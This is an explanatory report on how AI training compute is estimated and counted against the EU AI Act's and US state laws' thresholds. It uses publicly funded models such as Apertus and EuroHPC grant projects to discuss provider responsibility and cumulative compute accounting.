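The developers also estimate that, with the software working properly, a team could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, including overheads. At 40% utilisation, the planning figure from the previous section, those hours convert to 1.26×10^25 operations, nearly twice what the training required. Reserved time includes restarts and delays, so converting it to operations requires a much lower utilisation figure than converting time spent training.

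The team also tried training the smaller model with 8-bit numbers. This sped up training by only 26%, although peak speed doubled. After about 300 billion tokens, the model's error rose so much that the team returned to an earlier saved state and went back to 16 bits. The discarded training used about 1.5×10^22 operations, or 2% of the smaller model's total.

### Months of training on a shared machine

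Alps, a national supercomputer, has 10,752 GPUs. The run for the larger model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of them over several months, or up to 38% of the machine. CSCS awarded the grant under a single project number.

CSCS can split Alps into virtual clusters, each with its own software and update schedule. The machine learning cluster had about 1,500 nodes. CSCS could install updates for other users without changing the training nodes, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe as unusual flexibility for a supercomputer. The centre also set up a separate queue for very large jobs, kept spare nodes in case of hardware failure, and raised the time limit to 48 hours.

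Even with the longer limit, a run of several months had to be split into many jobs. Each job queued the next one once it had started properly, and a scheduler setting kept two from running at once. A few minutes before the limit, the scheduler signalled the job to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model's current state) and exit. At 48 hours per job, 90 days of training takes at least 45 jobs, and failures would add more.

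Failures came only a few hours apart on average, so the team also saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. At full scale, 250 steps took about 24 minutes, so a crash wasted about 12 minutes of computation on average. The repeated steps used GPU-hours but aren't included in the token count.

The run also grew during training. After 4.4 trillion tokens, the team doubled the number of nodes. The team had originally planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and later extended this to 15 trillion, which the training schedule allowed without a restart. By the team's own script, the planned run would have taken 4.0×10^24 operations, 40% fewer than the actual one.

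The extension made no legal difference for Apertus because both figures are below the threshold of 10^25 operations. But a run planned at 6×10^24 operations would reach the threshold if its developers extended it in the same proportion, and they would know this only when they decided on the extension.

### Apertus 1.5 and the AI Act

In the introduction and conclusion of their technical report, Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they designed the models to comply with the AI Act's data provisions. To do so, they removed text from websites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even if the text came from a copy made before the block. The Swiss telecoms company Swisscom (2025) adds that the developers took the Act's transparency obligations into account.

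The developers released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) follows the Commission's template for the summary providers must publish. It lists the institute as the provider and states that the institute hasn't signed the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for such providers. The form records the amount of training data, 17 trillion tokens of text, but has no field for the number of operations used in training. A provider can therefore complete the summary without revealing how close its model is to a compute threshold.

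According to Swiss AI's documentation page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers continued training the first version, adding 2 trillion tokens for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller one. If each added token took as much compute as a token in the original run, the larger model's total would be about 7.6×10^24 operations. This estimate leaves out the components that process images and sound.

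The estimate is less certain because Apertus 1.5 accepts inputs of up to 262,144 tokens, and attention takes more compute per token on longer inputs. By the original script's calculation, the 70-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 only if more than half of the 2 trillion new tokens came in maximum-length inputs. That is very unlikely, since developers normally keep such training short. If the share were 5%, as in Llama 3.1 405B, the Apertus total would be 7.8×10^24.

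At the original compute per token, training the larger Apertus model on about 5 trillion more tokens would take it past the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Public AI, which runs Apertus for international users, said in its 2026 announcement *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* that it expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years". If the developers build it by continuing to train the same model, they could cross the threshold without a single run of that size.

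### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European Union is supporting a project that could cross the threshold. In February 2026, the Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition with one winner. EuroHPC JU (2026) asks for a model with "a computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters" and offers up to 2.5% of its overall computing capacity for a year.

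The entry conditions excluded most users of public machines. The Italian supercomputing centre Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) says that a European-controlled company had to lead each bid. Applicants needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters and had to promise open weights and full compliance with the AI Act. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) mentions the required 400 billion parameters but gives no figure for training compute.

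Whether the model would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations depends on how many parameters it uses for each token and how many tokens it is trained on. If it used all 400 billion parameters for every token, it would pass the threshold after 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the data used to train the first Apertus. But the organisers encourage mixture-of-experts designs. A model with 400 billion parameters in total and 40 billion active for each token would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

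It is also unclear whether the award is large enough to pass the 10^25 threshold. By the previous section's calculation, it passes only if EuroHPC's capacity includes the newer GH200 chips. Even then, the low estimate is 1.1×10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, and 9×10^24, which is below the threshold, at the 32% that Apertus achieved.

Domyn's consortium also can't use the whole award for the final run if it wants to test designs first. Under its plan, the model's total compute could be above or below 10^25. If the total crosses that threshold, the consortium will have to notify the Commission, which also selected the consortium.

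The Large AI Grand Challenge of 2023 and 2024 required models of at least 30 billion parameters. According to Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge*, 94 companies competed for four prizes of 2 million computing hours each. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that EuroHPC then gave a fifth company, Multiverse Computing, 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5.

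Multiverse's prize may have provided more compute than the others, even though it was for less than half as many GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, its 800,000 hours on MareNostrum's H100s provide about 1.1×10^24 operations, compared with 9×10^23 for 2 million hours on Leonardo's A100s.

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, used its prize of GPU-hours on LUMI to develop TildeOpen 30B. Training the model took 3.6×10^23 operations, which is between a third and two-thirds of what the prize could provide at 40% utilisation, depending on which definition of a GPU-hour LUMI used. The size of a grant is therefore a poor guide to a model's compute, even when the grant was awarded for training only that model.

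### How typical are these projects?

Most grants of public machine time are much smaller than those used to train these models. Training the first Apertus 70B took as many GPU-hours as 120 maximum-size Fast Lane grants, or 1,200 Playground grants. An academic team would have needed about 17 of the largest AI for Science grants to train it.

EuroHPC's overall figures allow only a loose estimate of the average project's compute. If every node had four H100s, the average project's 62,000 node-hours would be about 250,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 3.5×10^23 operations. The real figure must be lower, because many of those hours were on CPUs or older GPUs. The total also mixes AI with physics, chemistry and other simulation work. A few very large awards pull up the average, such as EuroLingua GPT's 2.2 million node-hours, which equal those of 35 average projects. The typical AI project could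 be far below the average.

The table is biased towards models whose developers wanted to publish them and describe their training. A start-up that trains a private model with a Large Scale grant has no such reason to publish its token count. The table also leaves out many smaller models, such as the smallest EuroLLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Training it on 4 trillion tokens took about 4×10^22 operations, which is below the lower threshold. CSCS (2026) also describes 16 compact models, alongside Apertus 1.5, that the team derived from its larger ones.

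The table shows that several publicly funded teams have passed 10^23 operations, but not what share of projects do so. Working out that share would require EuroHPC to publish the size of each AI award, the number of models it produced and the operations each model took. Award sizes alone would mislead. For example, *Technical reports*, a set of lecture notes, lists a credit of "1.7 GPU hours" for EuroLLM-22B, which presumably means 1.7 million. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that would provide over four times the operations the table gives for the model.

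### The gap to private models

The largest published estimate for a private model far exceeds every total in the table. In September 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5×10^26 operations, 74 times the total for the first Apertus 70B. Companies have released many stronger models since then, so the gap is probably wider now.

The gap between public and private training compute used to be much narrower. Google's PaLM, released the same year as BLOOM, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. Its training took about 2.5×10^24 operations, between six and seven times BLOOM's total. From 2022 to 2025, the compute used by the leading public project in the table grew about 17-fold, while the private total grew 200-fold.

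The 10^26 threshold in California and New York is about 13 times the total compute for Apertus 1.5 70B. CSCS quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Swiss project, as saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Even if the team used all of Alps, its present machine, for nothing else, it would need almost five years at the utilisation of the first Apertus run to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for Grok 4.

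## Who is legally responsible for a model trained on a public machine?

xAI runs the data centre where it trained Grok 4, employs the people who trained it and sells access to the result. A regulator who starts from the owner of the chips will therefore find the company responsible for the model. On a shared public supercomputer, the same approach can lead to the wrong organisation. One body may own the machine and another run it, while a third pays for the project, a fourth holds the grant of machine time and a fifth publishes the finished model.

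European law avoids part of this problem by basing responsibility on who develops the model, or has it developed, and who puts it on the market, rather than on who controls the computer. In a public project, it can be hard to establish who filled either role.

### The definition of a provider

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose AI model as a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The provider need not charge for the model. Because the definition includes public bodies, a state university or national computing centre is not exempt simply because it is public.

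It matters who counts as a model's provider because the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only to providers, as the European Commission confirms in its answers to frequently asked questions. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as a user interface. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) points out that duties for high-risk systems can pass to distributors, importers or deployers. If a university turns out not to be the provider of its model, the hosting centre doesn't inherit the duties, and it's possible that nobody has them.

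The words "has developed" cover commissioned work. The Commission accepts that the organisation that trains a model may not be the one "contractually, economically, and/or technically in charge of the development". It decides case by case under whose authority the training took place, and contracts are one factor. A start-up could hire a specialist firm to run its training jobs on MareNostrum 5 and still be the provider, as long as it released the model as its own.

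### Hosting centres, owners and grant holders

A hosting centre that only supplies machine time seems to meet neither condition. It runs the hardware and schedules the jobs, but it doesn't choose the training data, design the model or publish the result. None of the European Commission's examples of providers involves a supplier of computing time. In the closest example, a developer uploads a model to an online repository run by someone else, and the provider is the developer rather than the repository's operator. Like that operator, a supercomputing centre has infrastructure that handles someone else's model, though at an earlier stage.

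But many centres supply more than computing time. AI Factories also offer expert help, and it is not always clear whether they are supporting users or developing a model with them. An engineer who makes a team's code run faster is probably giving support, while one who helps design the model and manages the training run is closer to developing it. Even then, the centre would be a provider only if it also placed the model on the market under its own name.

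The Barcelona Supercomputing Center meets both conditions with Salamandra. It runs MareNostrum 5, and it developed the model and released it as its own. If that release counts as placing the model on the market, the centre that hosts the machine is also the model's provider.

CSCS, which runs the Alps machine in Switzerland, is a harder case. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, credits the centre's engineers as well as its infrastructure. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announces the latest version as a joint release by EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS. Because the centre helped to build the model and put its name on the release, it could plausibly count as a provider. But the official summary of the training data names the Swiss National AI Institute instead. That declaration gives regulators a contact, but it may not settle who is legally responsible, because the Commission looks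 at the facts of each case.

Funding alone doesn't make an organisation a provider either. According to EPFL, CSCS put more than 10 million GPU-hours into Apertus and related models, the ETH Board provided funding, and Swisscom was the main outside contributor. None of these contributions is enough under the definition, although a funder that specifies the model it wants comes closer to meeting it. EuroHPC and the Commission set a minimum model size for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge and are giving the winner machine time, so they are arguably having a model developed. To become its provider, they would also need to release it under their own name. If the Commission did so, it would have to enforce the Act against itself.

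The definition of a provider doesn't mention grants of machine time. For most company grants this makes no difference, because the start-up that receives the machine time also trains and sells the model. At universities, a professor often holds the grant. An individual can be a provider, but if the university publishes the model in its own name, the university is the more natural candidate.

### Consortia

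Under the Commission's rule for jointly developed models, if a consortium has a model developed for it and places it on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider. The consortium itself might be the provider instead, and the Commission again decides case by case.

OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build a family of open language models, shows how much this leaves unresolved. According to Charles University in Prague, the project has 20 partners, including research institutions, companies and EuroHPC centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University coordinates it, and Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. The partners listed in OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* include the Barcelona centre and Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, which both run large supercomputers. The usual rule would make Charles University the provider.

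Suppose, though, that a research institute in such a consortium holds the grant, a university coordinates the project, and a company uploads the finished model. The institute fits the definition of a provider least well, because holding the compute hours is neither developing nor publishing the model. Whether the university or the company is the provider depends on whose model the release appears to be. If the company uploads it to an account in the project's name, on behalf of all the partners, the usual rule points to the university. If the company releases it as its own product, the company fits the Act's wording better, because the provider must place the model on the market under its own name. The guidelines can't override that requirement, since they only interpret the Act.

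Treating the consortium as the provider fits a shared release, but many research consortia are agreements between organisations and have no legal existence of their own. The phrase "other body" in the definition may be broad enough to include them, but the Commission would still need somebody to pay a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a coordinator with an annual income below €500 million, which includes many universities, the limit is therefore €15 million. Partners would be wise to agree before training starts who will act as provider and how they would share a fine. Such a contract is evidence of who was in charge, though the Commission can look beyond it.

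| Project | Who runs the machine | Who develops the model | Likely provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamandra | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | The same centre | The same centre |
| Apertus 1.5 | CSCS | EPFL and ETH Zurich, with CSCS | Swiss National AI Institute, by its own declaration |
| OpenEuroLLM | Several centres, some of them partners | 20 partners | Charles University or the consortium |
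| EUROPA | Centres hosting EuroHPC machines | Consortium led by Domyn | Domyn or the consortium |

The last column assumes that each release counts as placing on the market.

### When does a university place a model on the market?

Under the Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supply is free. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public repository for direct download, which is how most universities release their weights (the parameter values that let others run a model).

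That example would cover nearly every academic release if read alone, but the Commission says its examples need case-by-case assessment in line with the Act's definitions, which require commercial activity. In its FAQ, the Commission says only that an open-source release "can" constitute placing on the market. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, describes the limits of commercial activity as a somewhat open question.

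The guide draws on two other European texts. One is the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, which the AI guidelines also cite. It describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, which non-profit organisations may also do. Relevant factors include how regularly they supply the product, what kind of product it is and what they intend. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial activity.

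The other text is the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Under one of its recitals, supplying free and open-source software isn't a commercial activity if the maker doesn't monetise it. That would exclude most university models. But according to the guide, the recital probably doesn't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act, so the Blue Guide's factors are the safer test.

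By those factors, a research group that uploads one set of weights alongside a paper has a good argument that it isn't acting commercially. Larger public projects have a weaker argument. The Apertus team has released two versions within a year, with another expected, and EPFL promotes the model to companies as adaptable to their needs. OpenEuroLLM's stated purpose is to build models for commercial, industrial and public services. Both look like regular supply to businesses, even though the downloads are free.

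A model can count as placed on the market even if its weights stay private. The Commission also counts internal use that is essential for providing a service to third parties or that affects people's rights in the EU. A university that used an unreleased model to rank applicants could therefore be placing it on the market. A separate, limited exclusion covers models developed solely for scientific research.

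Providers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it if they place a model on the EU market, and they normally have to appoint a representative in the EU before doing so. Open-source providers are exempt from appointing a representative unless their model has systemic risk. The Swiss National AI Institute names no representative in its summary for Apertus 1.5, which is consistent with the exemption. If Apertus 2 passed 10^25 operations, the exemption would no longer apply.

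A team outside Europe can also exclude the EU market if it does so clearly and unequivocally. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. It could be responsible for a model trained on an American public machine where it never had an account, and for compute it can estimate only from what the American team discloses.

A university that is unsure whether it is the provider of an open-source model trained with less than 10^25 operations can treat itself as one with little extra work, because it would only need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* project, which evaluates these summaries, has found 80 of them and cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance. Above 10^25 operations, the open-source exemptions no longer apply, and a mistake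 about who is the provider has much more serious consequences.

### Who knows enough to notify the Commission?

The provider must estimate compute before pre-training and, if the model will pass 10^25 operations, notify the Commission within two weeks. The duty to notify can arise at any point in the model's lifecycle, even if the first estimate was low.

A public project that wins its machine time in stages may cross the threshold partway through. In March 2026, a year into the project, Hajič told OpenEuroLLM (2026) that securing enough compute for the final models remained a significant challenge. Suppose a consortium has a grant worth 6×10^24 operations and has applied for another of the same size. Its initial estimate is below the threshold. If it wins the second grant and plans to use all of it on the same model, the expected total rises to 1.2×10^25, and the two-week period begins then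 at the latest.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. A team with good reason to expect a renewal may therefore have to notify before the award letter arrives.

Two weeks is a short deadline for a consortium with 20 partners. At the pace the Apertus team thought possible on 4,096 GPUs, a run performs about 10^24 operations in two weeks, a tenth of the threshold. A coordinator who collects figures from partners once a quarter could learn long after the deadline that the model had crossed the threshold.

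No single partner is likely to have all the figures. The engineers running the training know the number of parameters, the tokens processed and the training speed. The grant holder knows how many hours remain and which applications are pending. The hosting centre has job records, but these show hours rather than operations and may not show which model a job was training. Another partner may be generating synthetic data on a different machine, and if that data isn't public, the operations used to make it count towards the 10^25 threshold.

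The coordinator is usually the responsible party, but it may have the least direct access to information about the compute used. A university that manages the contracts and reports to the funder might never see a training log. It therefore needs an agreement that requires partners to report their compute during training and to warn it before they extend a run.

Regulators can't easily fill the gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources in the technical documentation that providers must give the AI Office on request. But open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, and most of the large public models are open, so the notification could be the first compute estimate the Commission receives. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider. The extra duties then apply from when the model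 met the legal condition, which may be months before the Commission found out.

### Developers in American state law

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to do so. A team can therefore become a frontier developer before it releases anything, and the name on the release doesn't determine who the developer is. A hosting centre that only supplies computing time would have a good argument that its users do the training.

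"Person" in SB 53 covers individuals, companies, associations and other nongovernmental organisations, as well as groups of persons acting in concert. Under the last category, California could treat the partners in a research consortium as one developer without having to pick a coordinator. A private university such as Stanford is clearly a person under this definition, but a state university could argue that the word "nongovernmental" excludes it because it is part of government.

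SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A wealthy private university could exceed that figure through tuition, hospitals and research grants without earning anything from AI. The revenue test would matter only if the university also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

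The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. Later amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test and brought the definitions close to California's. The definition of a developer in Illinois's SB 315 is unconfirmed, as is its compute figure, so a team in Illinois should check the enacted text before assuming that California's definitions apply.

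## How is compute added up across grants, machines and partners?

Once a consortium has settled which partner is the provider, that partner needs a single compute total for each model. Converting the hours on the project's grant into operations gives that total only if the grant produced exactly one model and that model used no other grant. Projects on shared machines rarely meet either condition. One grant often covers dozens of experiments and several models, and a model may use several grants on different machines over a number of years.

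Converting a project's total GPU-hours into operations can overstate the compute used for a single model. CSCS put more than 10 million GPU-hours into Apertus and related models. At the 32% utilisation of the main training run, those hours convert to 1.1×10^25 operations, which is over the systemic-risk threshold, but even the larger Apertus 1.5 took only about 7.6×10^24. Counting only the extra training for version 1.5 would instead give too low a figure, about 9×10^23 operations, because it leaves out the 6.7×10^24 used to train the version it started from.

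### The narrow count and the cumulative count

The European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For most models, it means the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the provider must use the cumulative count, which generally includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

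Suppose a team uses 9×10^22 operations to train a model and another 3×10^22 to generate private text to train it on. The project has used 1.2×10^23 operations in total, but the narrow count includes only the 9×10^22 used for training, so the model stays below the lower European threshold. A team near 10^25 operations would have to count both.

A team can usually take the narrow count from its training records, provided it counts every run whose updates remain in the released weights. That includes fine-tuning, but presumably not the 8-bit training that the Apertus team abandoned, because none of those updates were kept.

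A new grant does not restart a model's compute count. In the European Commission's view, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. An earlier draft, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than about a third of the relevant threshold. The final guidelines drop this rule, so earlier operations still count, however many grants and years separate two rounds of training.

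### What the cumulative count includes

Synthetic data is the main addition to the count. If a model trains on machine-generated data that isn't publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that produced the data, including those for samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a team that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

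An estimate that leaves out discarded samples can be far too low. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.8×10^23 operations to generate 1.3 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. If the team keeps a tenth of the text, the finished dataset has 130 billion tokens. A coordinator who saw only that dataset would estimate about 1.8×10^22 operations, a tenth of the actual number.

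Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public data. The Commission doesn't limit this exclusion to data generated by others, so a partner could apparently exclude the compute it used to generate a dataset by publishing the dataset.

The provider can also leave out several other kinds of work:

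- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- exploratory research that improves the model only through what people learn from it;
- failed experiments in generating synthetic data;
- the training of a parent model used for distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

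The exclusion for distillation covers only the parent model's training. If the parent model generates private text to train the new model, the operations used to generate that text still appear to be synthetic data generation, and so count toward the new model's compute.

These exclusions can cover most of a grant. A team might spend a six-month allocation training fifty small models to compare different mixtures of data. If it uses only the results to choose a mixture and discards the models, none of that compute counts towards the final model, but if it builds the final model from one of the small ones, that small model's training does count. A job record showing the project, the chips and the hours would look the same in both cases.

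A centre cannot check the figures by adding up the compute totals for each model. If three models train on the same private dataset, each provider must include all the compute used to generate it, so the three totals can add up to more operations than the machines performed.

### Inherited and merged weights

Many publicly funded teams take an open model and continue training it, often on languages that its developers neglected. The European Commission tells providers to include the compute used to produce any existing weights they build into a model, whether they merge several sets of weights or start from one. It says this only about the cumulative count, and it is unclear whether the narrow count also includes this compute.

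Merging models raises the risk of counting the same operations twice. Suppose two partners start from the same base model, which took 2×10^24 operations to train. Each trains its own copy for another 5×10^23 operations on a different machine, and then they average the two sets of weights. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the two extra runs, for a total of 3×10^24. Adding the full history of each copy would give 5×10^24, because the base would be counted twice.

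Erben and colleagues treat some other combinations more leniently. If a team built ten separate models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model, the sum would be 10^26. They suggest using the largest single figure, 10^25, because the combination mostly uses abilities the parts already had. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way by adding many slightly smaller models to a large one. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exception, so a provider would be safer using the sum.

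The same question arises when one partner supplies a component. If a laboratory trains an image encoder on its own machine and the consortium builds it into a language model, Erben and colleagues add the compute for both. They wouldn't add up the compute of separate models connected only by a program that chooses which one answers each question, because connecting them this way doesn't change any parameters.

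### When does a modification make a team the provider?

Under the Commission's test, a team that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The extra training for Apertus 1.5 used about 13% of the original model's compute for the larger model and about 27% for the smaller one. An unrelated team doing the same work would have stayed below a third in both cases.

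The draft set a fixed figure of about 3×10^21 operations, a third of the 10^22 threshold it then proposed for general-purpose models. A Playground grant on H100s provides about twice the fixed figure, so even the smallest company grant could have turned a start-up into a provider. The Commission now prefers a relative test because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. In its comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick expects the guidelines to change further as technology does.

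A fixed limit still applies if the team doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. The limit is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other model. The lower limit is about 23,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, less than half of the largest Fast Lane grant. By contrast, a team modifying the first Apertus 70B could use about 1.6 million H100-hours before reaching a third of that model's compute. A small team can therefore avoid becoming a provider if the base model is well documented. A parameter count and a token count are usually enough for an estimate.

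To meet the basic duties, a team that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification and the data it used. The team may not benefit from the extra time that the Act allows for models released before August 2025. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that a third party that significantly changes such a model seems to have had duties since 2 August 2025.

### A worked example

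Suppose a consortium starts from an open model that another developer trained with 6.7×10^24 operations, about as many as were used to train the first Apertus 70B. The consortium wins 1.5 million GPU-hours on an A100 machine and later 2 million on a machine with H100-class chips. It uses all these hours for continued training at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. Another partner in the consortium uses 1.8×10^23 operations to generate synthetic data, which it doesn't publish.

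| Contribution | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Open starting model | From its documentation | 6.7×10^24 |
| First grant | 1.5 million A100-hours | 6.7×10^23 |
| Second grant | 2 million H100-class hours | 2.8×10^24 |
| Partner's synthetic data | 70 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 1.8×10^23 |
| Cumulative total | Sum of the above | 1.04×10^25 |

On this reading of the guidelines, the model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, even though the project itself used only about 3.7×10^24 operations. None of the hosting centres would notice anything unusual, because the largest single grant provided just over a quarter of the threshold amount.

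The consortium also becomes the provider of the modified model. The consortium's training took 3.5×10^24 operations, about 53% of the original model's compute. If the consortium used the A100 grant first, it would pass the one-third threshold about 1.1 million hours into the second grant. With the synthetic data already finished, the cumulative total would pass 10^25 after about 1.7 million hours.

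With the permitted 30% margin, the true total could be between about 0.7×10^25 and 1.35×10^25, so it could fall on either side of the 10^25 threshold. If the consortium trained at the 32% utilisation that the Apertus team achieved, the best estimate would fall to 0.97×10^25, just below the threshold. It is above 10^25 only if utilisation exceeds about 35%. The one-third test requires utilisation of only about 25%.

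Most of the uncertainty may come from work the consortium had no part in. The original model accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total, so a 30% error in its published figure would change the sum by 2×10^24 operations, more than ten times the compute for the synthetic data. Careful measurement on the two public machines can't correct that error.

GPU-hours spent generating text also need to be converted differently from those spent training, because generation often uses chips much less efficiently. Converting the data partner's GPU-hours at 40% utilization could therefore greatly overstate its compute, so the table estimates it from parameter and token counts instead.

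The total would be 1.0×10^25 operations when rounded to two significant figures for the notification, so the model would appear to be exactly at the threshold. The consortium should explain in the notification that its unrounded estimate is higher.

### Does the law require the sum?

The Commission's annex is the strongest support for adding the original model's compute. It includes earlier training in the cumulative count in cases of weight initialisation, which means starting a model from existing weights. Continued training of an open model fits that description.

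The European Commission was more explicit in the draft. If the original model had no systemic risk and the modifier knew that model's compute, or could reasonably be expected to know it, the Commission would have added the compute used for the modification and compared the total with the 10^25 threshold. It reasoned that the original developer would never have had to assess systemic risk, so any risk in the modified model would otherwise go unexamined. The modifier, as the new provider, would have had to assess the whole model afresh.

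The final section on modifiers doesn't repeat this rule and covers only models that already had systemic risk before the modification. A consortium could argue that the Commission dropped the sum on purpose, and that the consortium should therefore answer only for its own 3.7×10^24 operations. But the Commission may just as well have thought that the annex made the rule unnecessary.

The annex seems the better guide, because the cumulative count is meant to reflect a model's capabilities, which don't depend on who paid for each part of the training. But this is only one reading of non-binding guidelines, so a consortium in this position has good reason to ask the AI Office before the second grant begins. According to CADE, the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue now that it can impose fines.

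Even if the compute is added up correctly, the final text leaves a gap that the draft would have closed. Suppose a model is trained with 9×10^24 operations and an unrelated team adds 1.5×10^24, bringing the total to 1.05×10^25. The added compute is only 17% of the original amount, below the indicative one-third criterion, so under that criterion the team isn't the provider of the modified model. The original developer neither did the extra training nor asked for it. A model could therefore pass the systemic-risk threshold without anyone clearly having to notify the Commission. The Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, since the criterion is only indicative.

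A chain of small projects could have the same effect. If several teams each add a fifth of the existing compute and publish the result, no single team reaches a third. Partners in one consortium would find it hard to do this, because a team that works on the provider's behalf isn't a separate modifier. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether a team is separate. Teams that receive successive public grants and have never worked together have a stronger argument that they are separate modifiers.

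### Seven principles for counting

The EU's way of drawing up the total isn't the only one. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, set out seven principles for any law that uses cost or compute thresholds:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that a project spends on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out the cost of existing resources that are openly available.
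3. Leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't practical.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which can trigger duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

They worry mainly that developers will exploit a narrow count. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained partly on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1. Under the first principle, a developer would have to count the compute used for such a teacher model and for discarded branches of training, but the Commission's final guidelines exclude both.

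On a shared machine, the first principle would bring the count closer to the hours on the grant, because failed runs would be included. But it would also count exploration toward the threshold. A university that spent half its allocation on experiments would report a much higher figure than a company that already knew what worked, even if their models had similar abilities. The principle would also need a rule for dividing the compute spent on research that several projects used. Casper and colleagues accept that some such grey areas are inevitable.

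The second principle has the largest effect on the worked example. If the consortium can leave out the open starting model, its total falls from 1.04×10^25 operations to 3.7×10^24. Casper and colleagues support this exclusion because the records behind open models are often inconsistent, and because an open model already gives everyone the same capabilities without effort. The first reason is fairly strong for a public project, which may be unable to check the figure that makes up most of its total. The second is weaker once someone has added 3.5×10^24 operations of training, because the resulting model may be much more capable than what was freely available before.

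Casper and colleagues suggest an exception under which regulators might still count an open resource if the developer itself released it recently, for example within six months before work on the new model began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of the count. They define a developer to include several organisations in a formal partnership, so the exception depends on who belongs to the partnership. If the team behind the open starting model had released it three months earlier and then joined the consortium, the 6.7×10^24 operations would return to the total. The exception would also stop a partner from excluding its synthetic data from the count by publishing it just before the project started.

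Erben and colleagues reject the third principle. They warn that developers can't easily separate safety work from capabilities work, and that exempting safety work would make the count less coherent. The Commission excludes safety evaluations from the count but includes fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests, because fine-tuning updates the parameters.

Itemised reports would help shared projects most. In the report that Casper and colleagues describe, the developer lists each activity separately, with its purpose, its use of open resources, the estimates involved, the calculation and the final figure. A consortium could put its two grants, its partner's data generation and its starting model on separate lines, much as in the table above. A regulator who disagreed about counting the starting model could then remove that line without reconstructing the rest.

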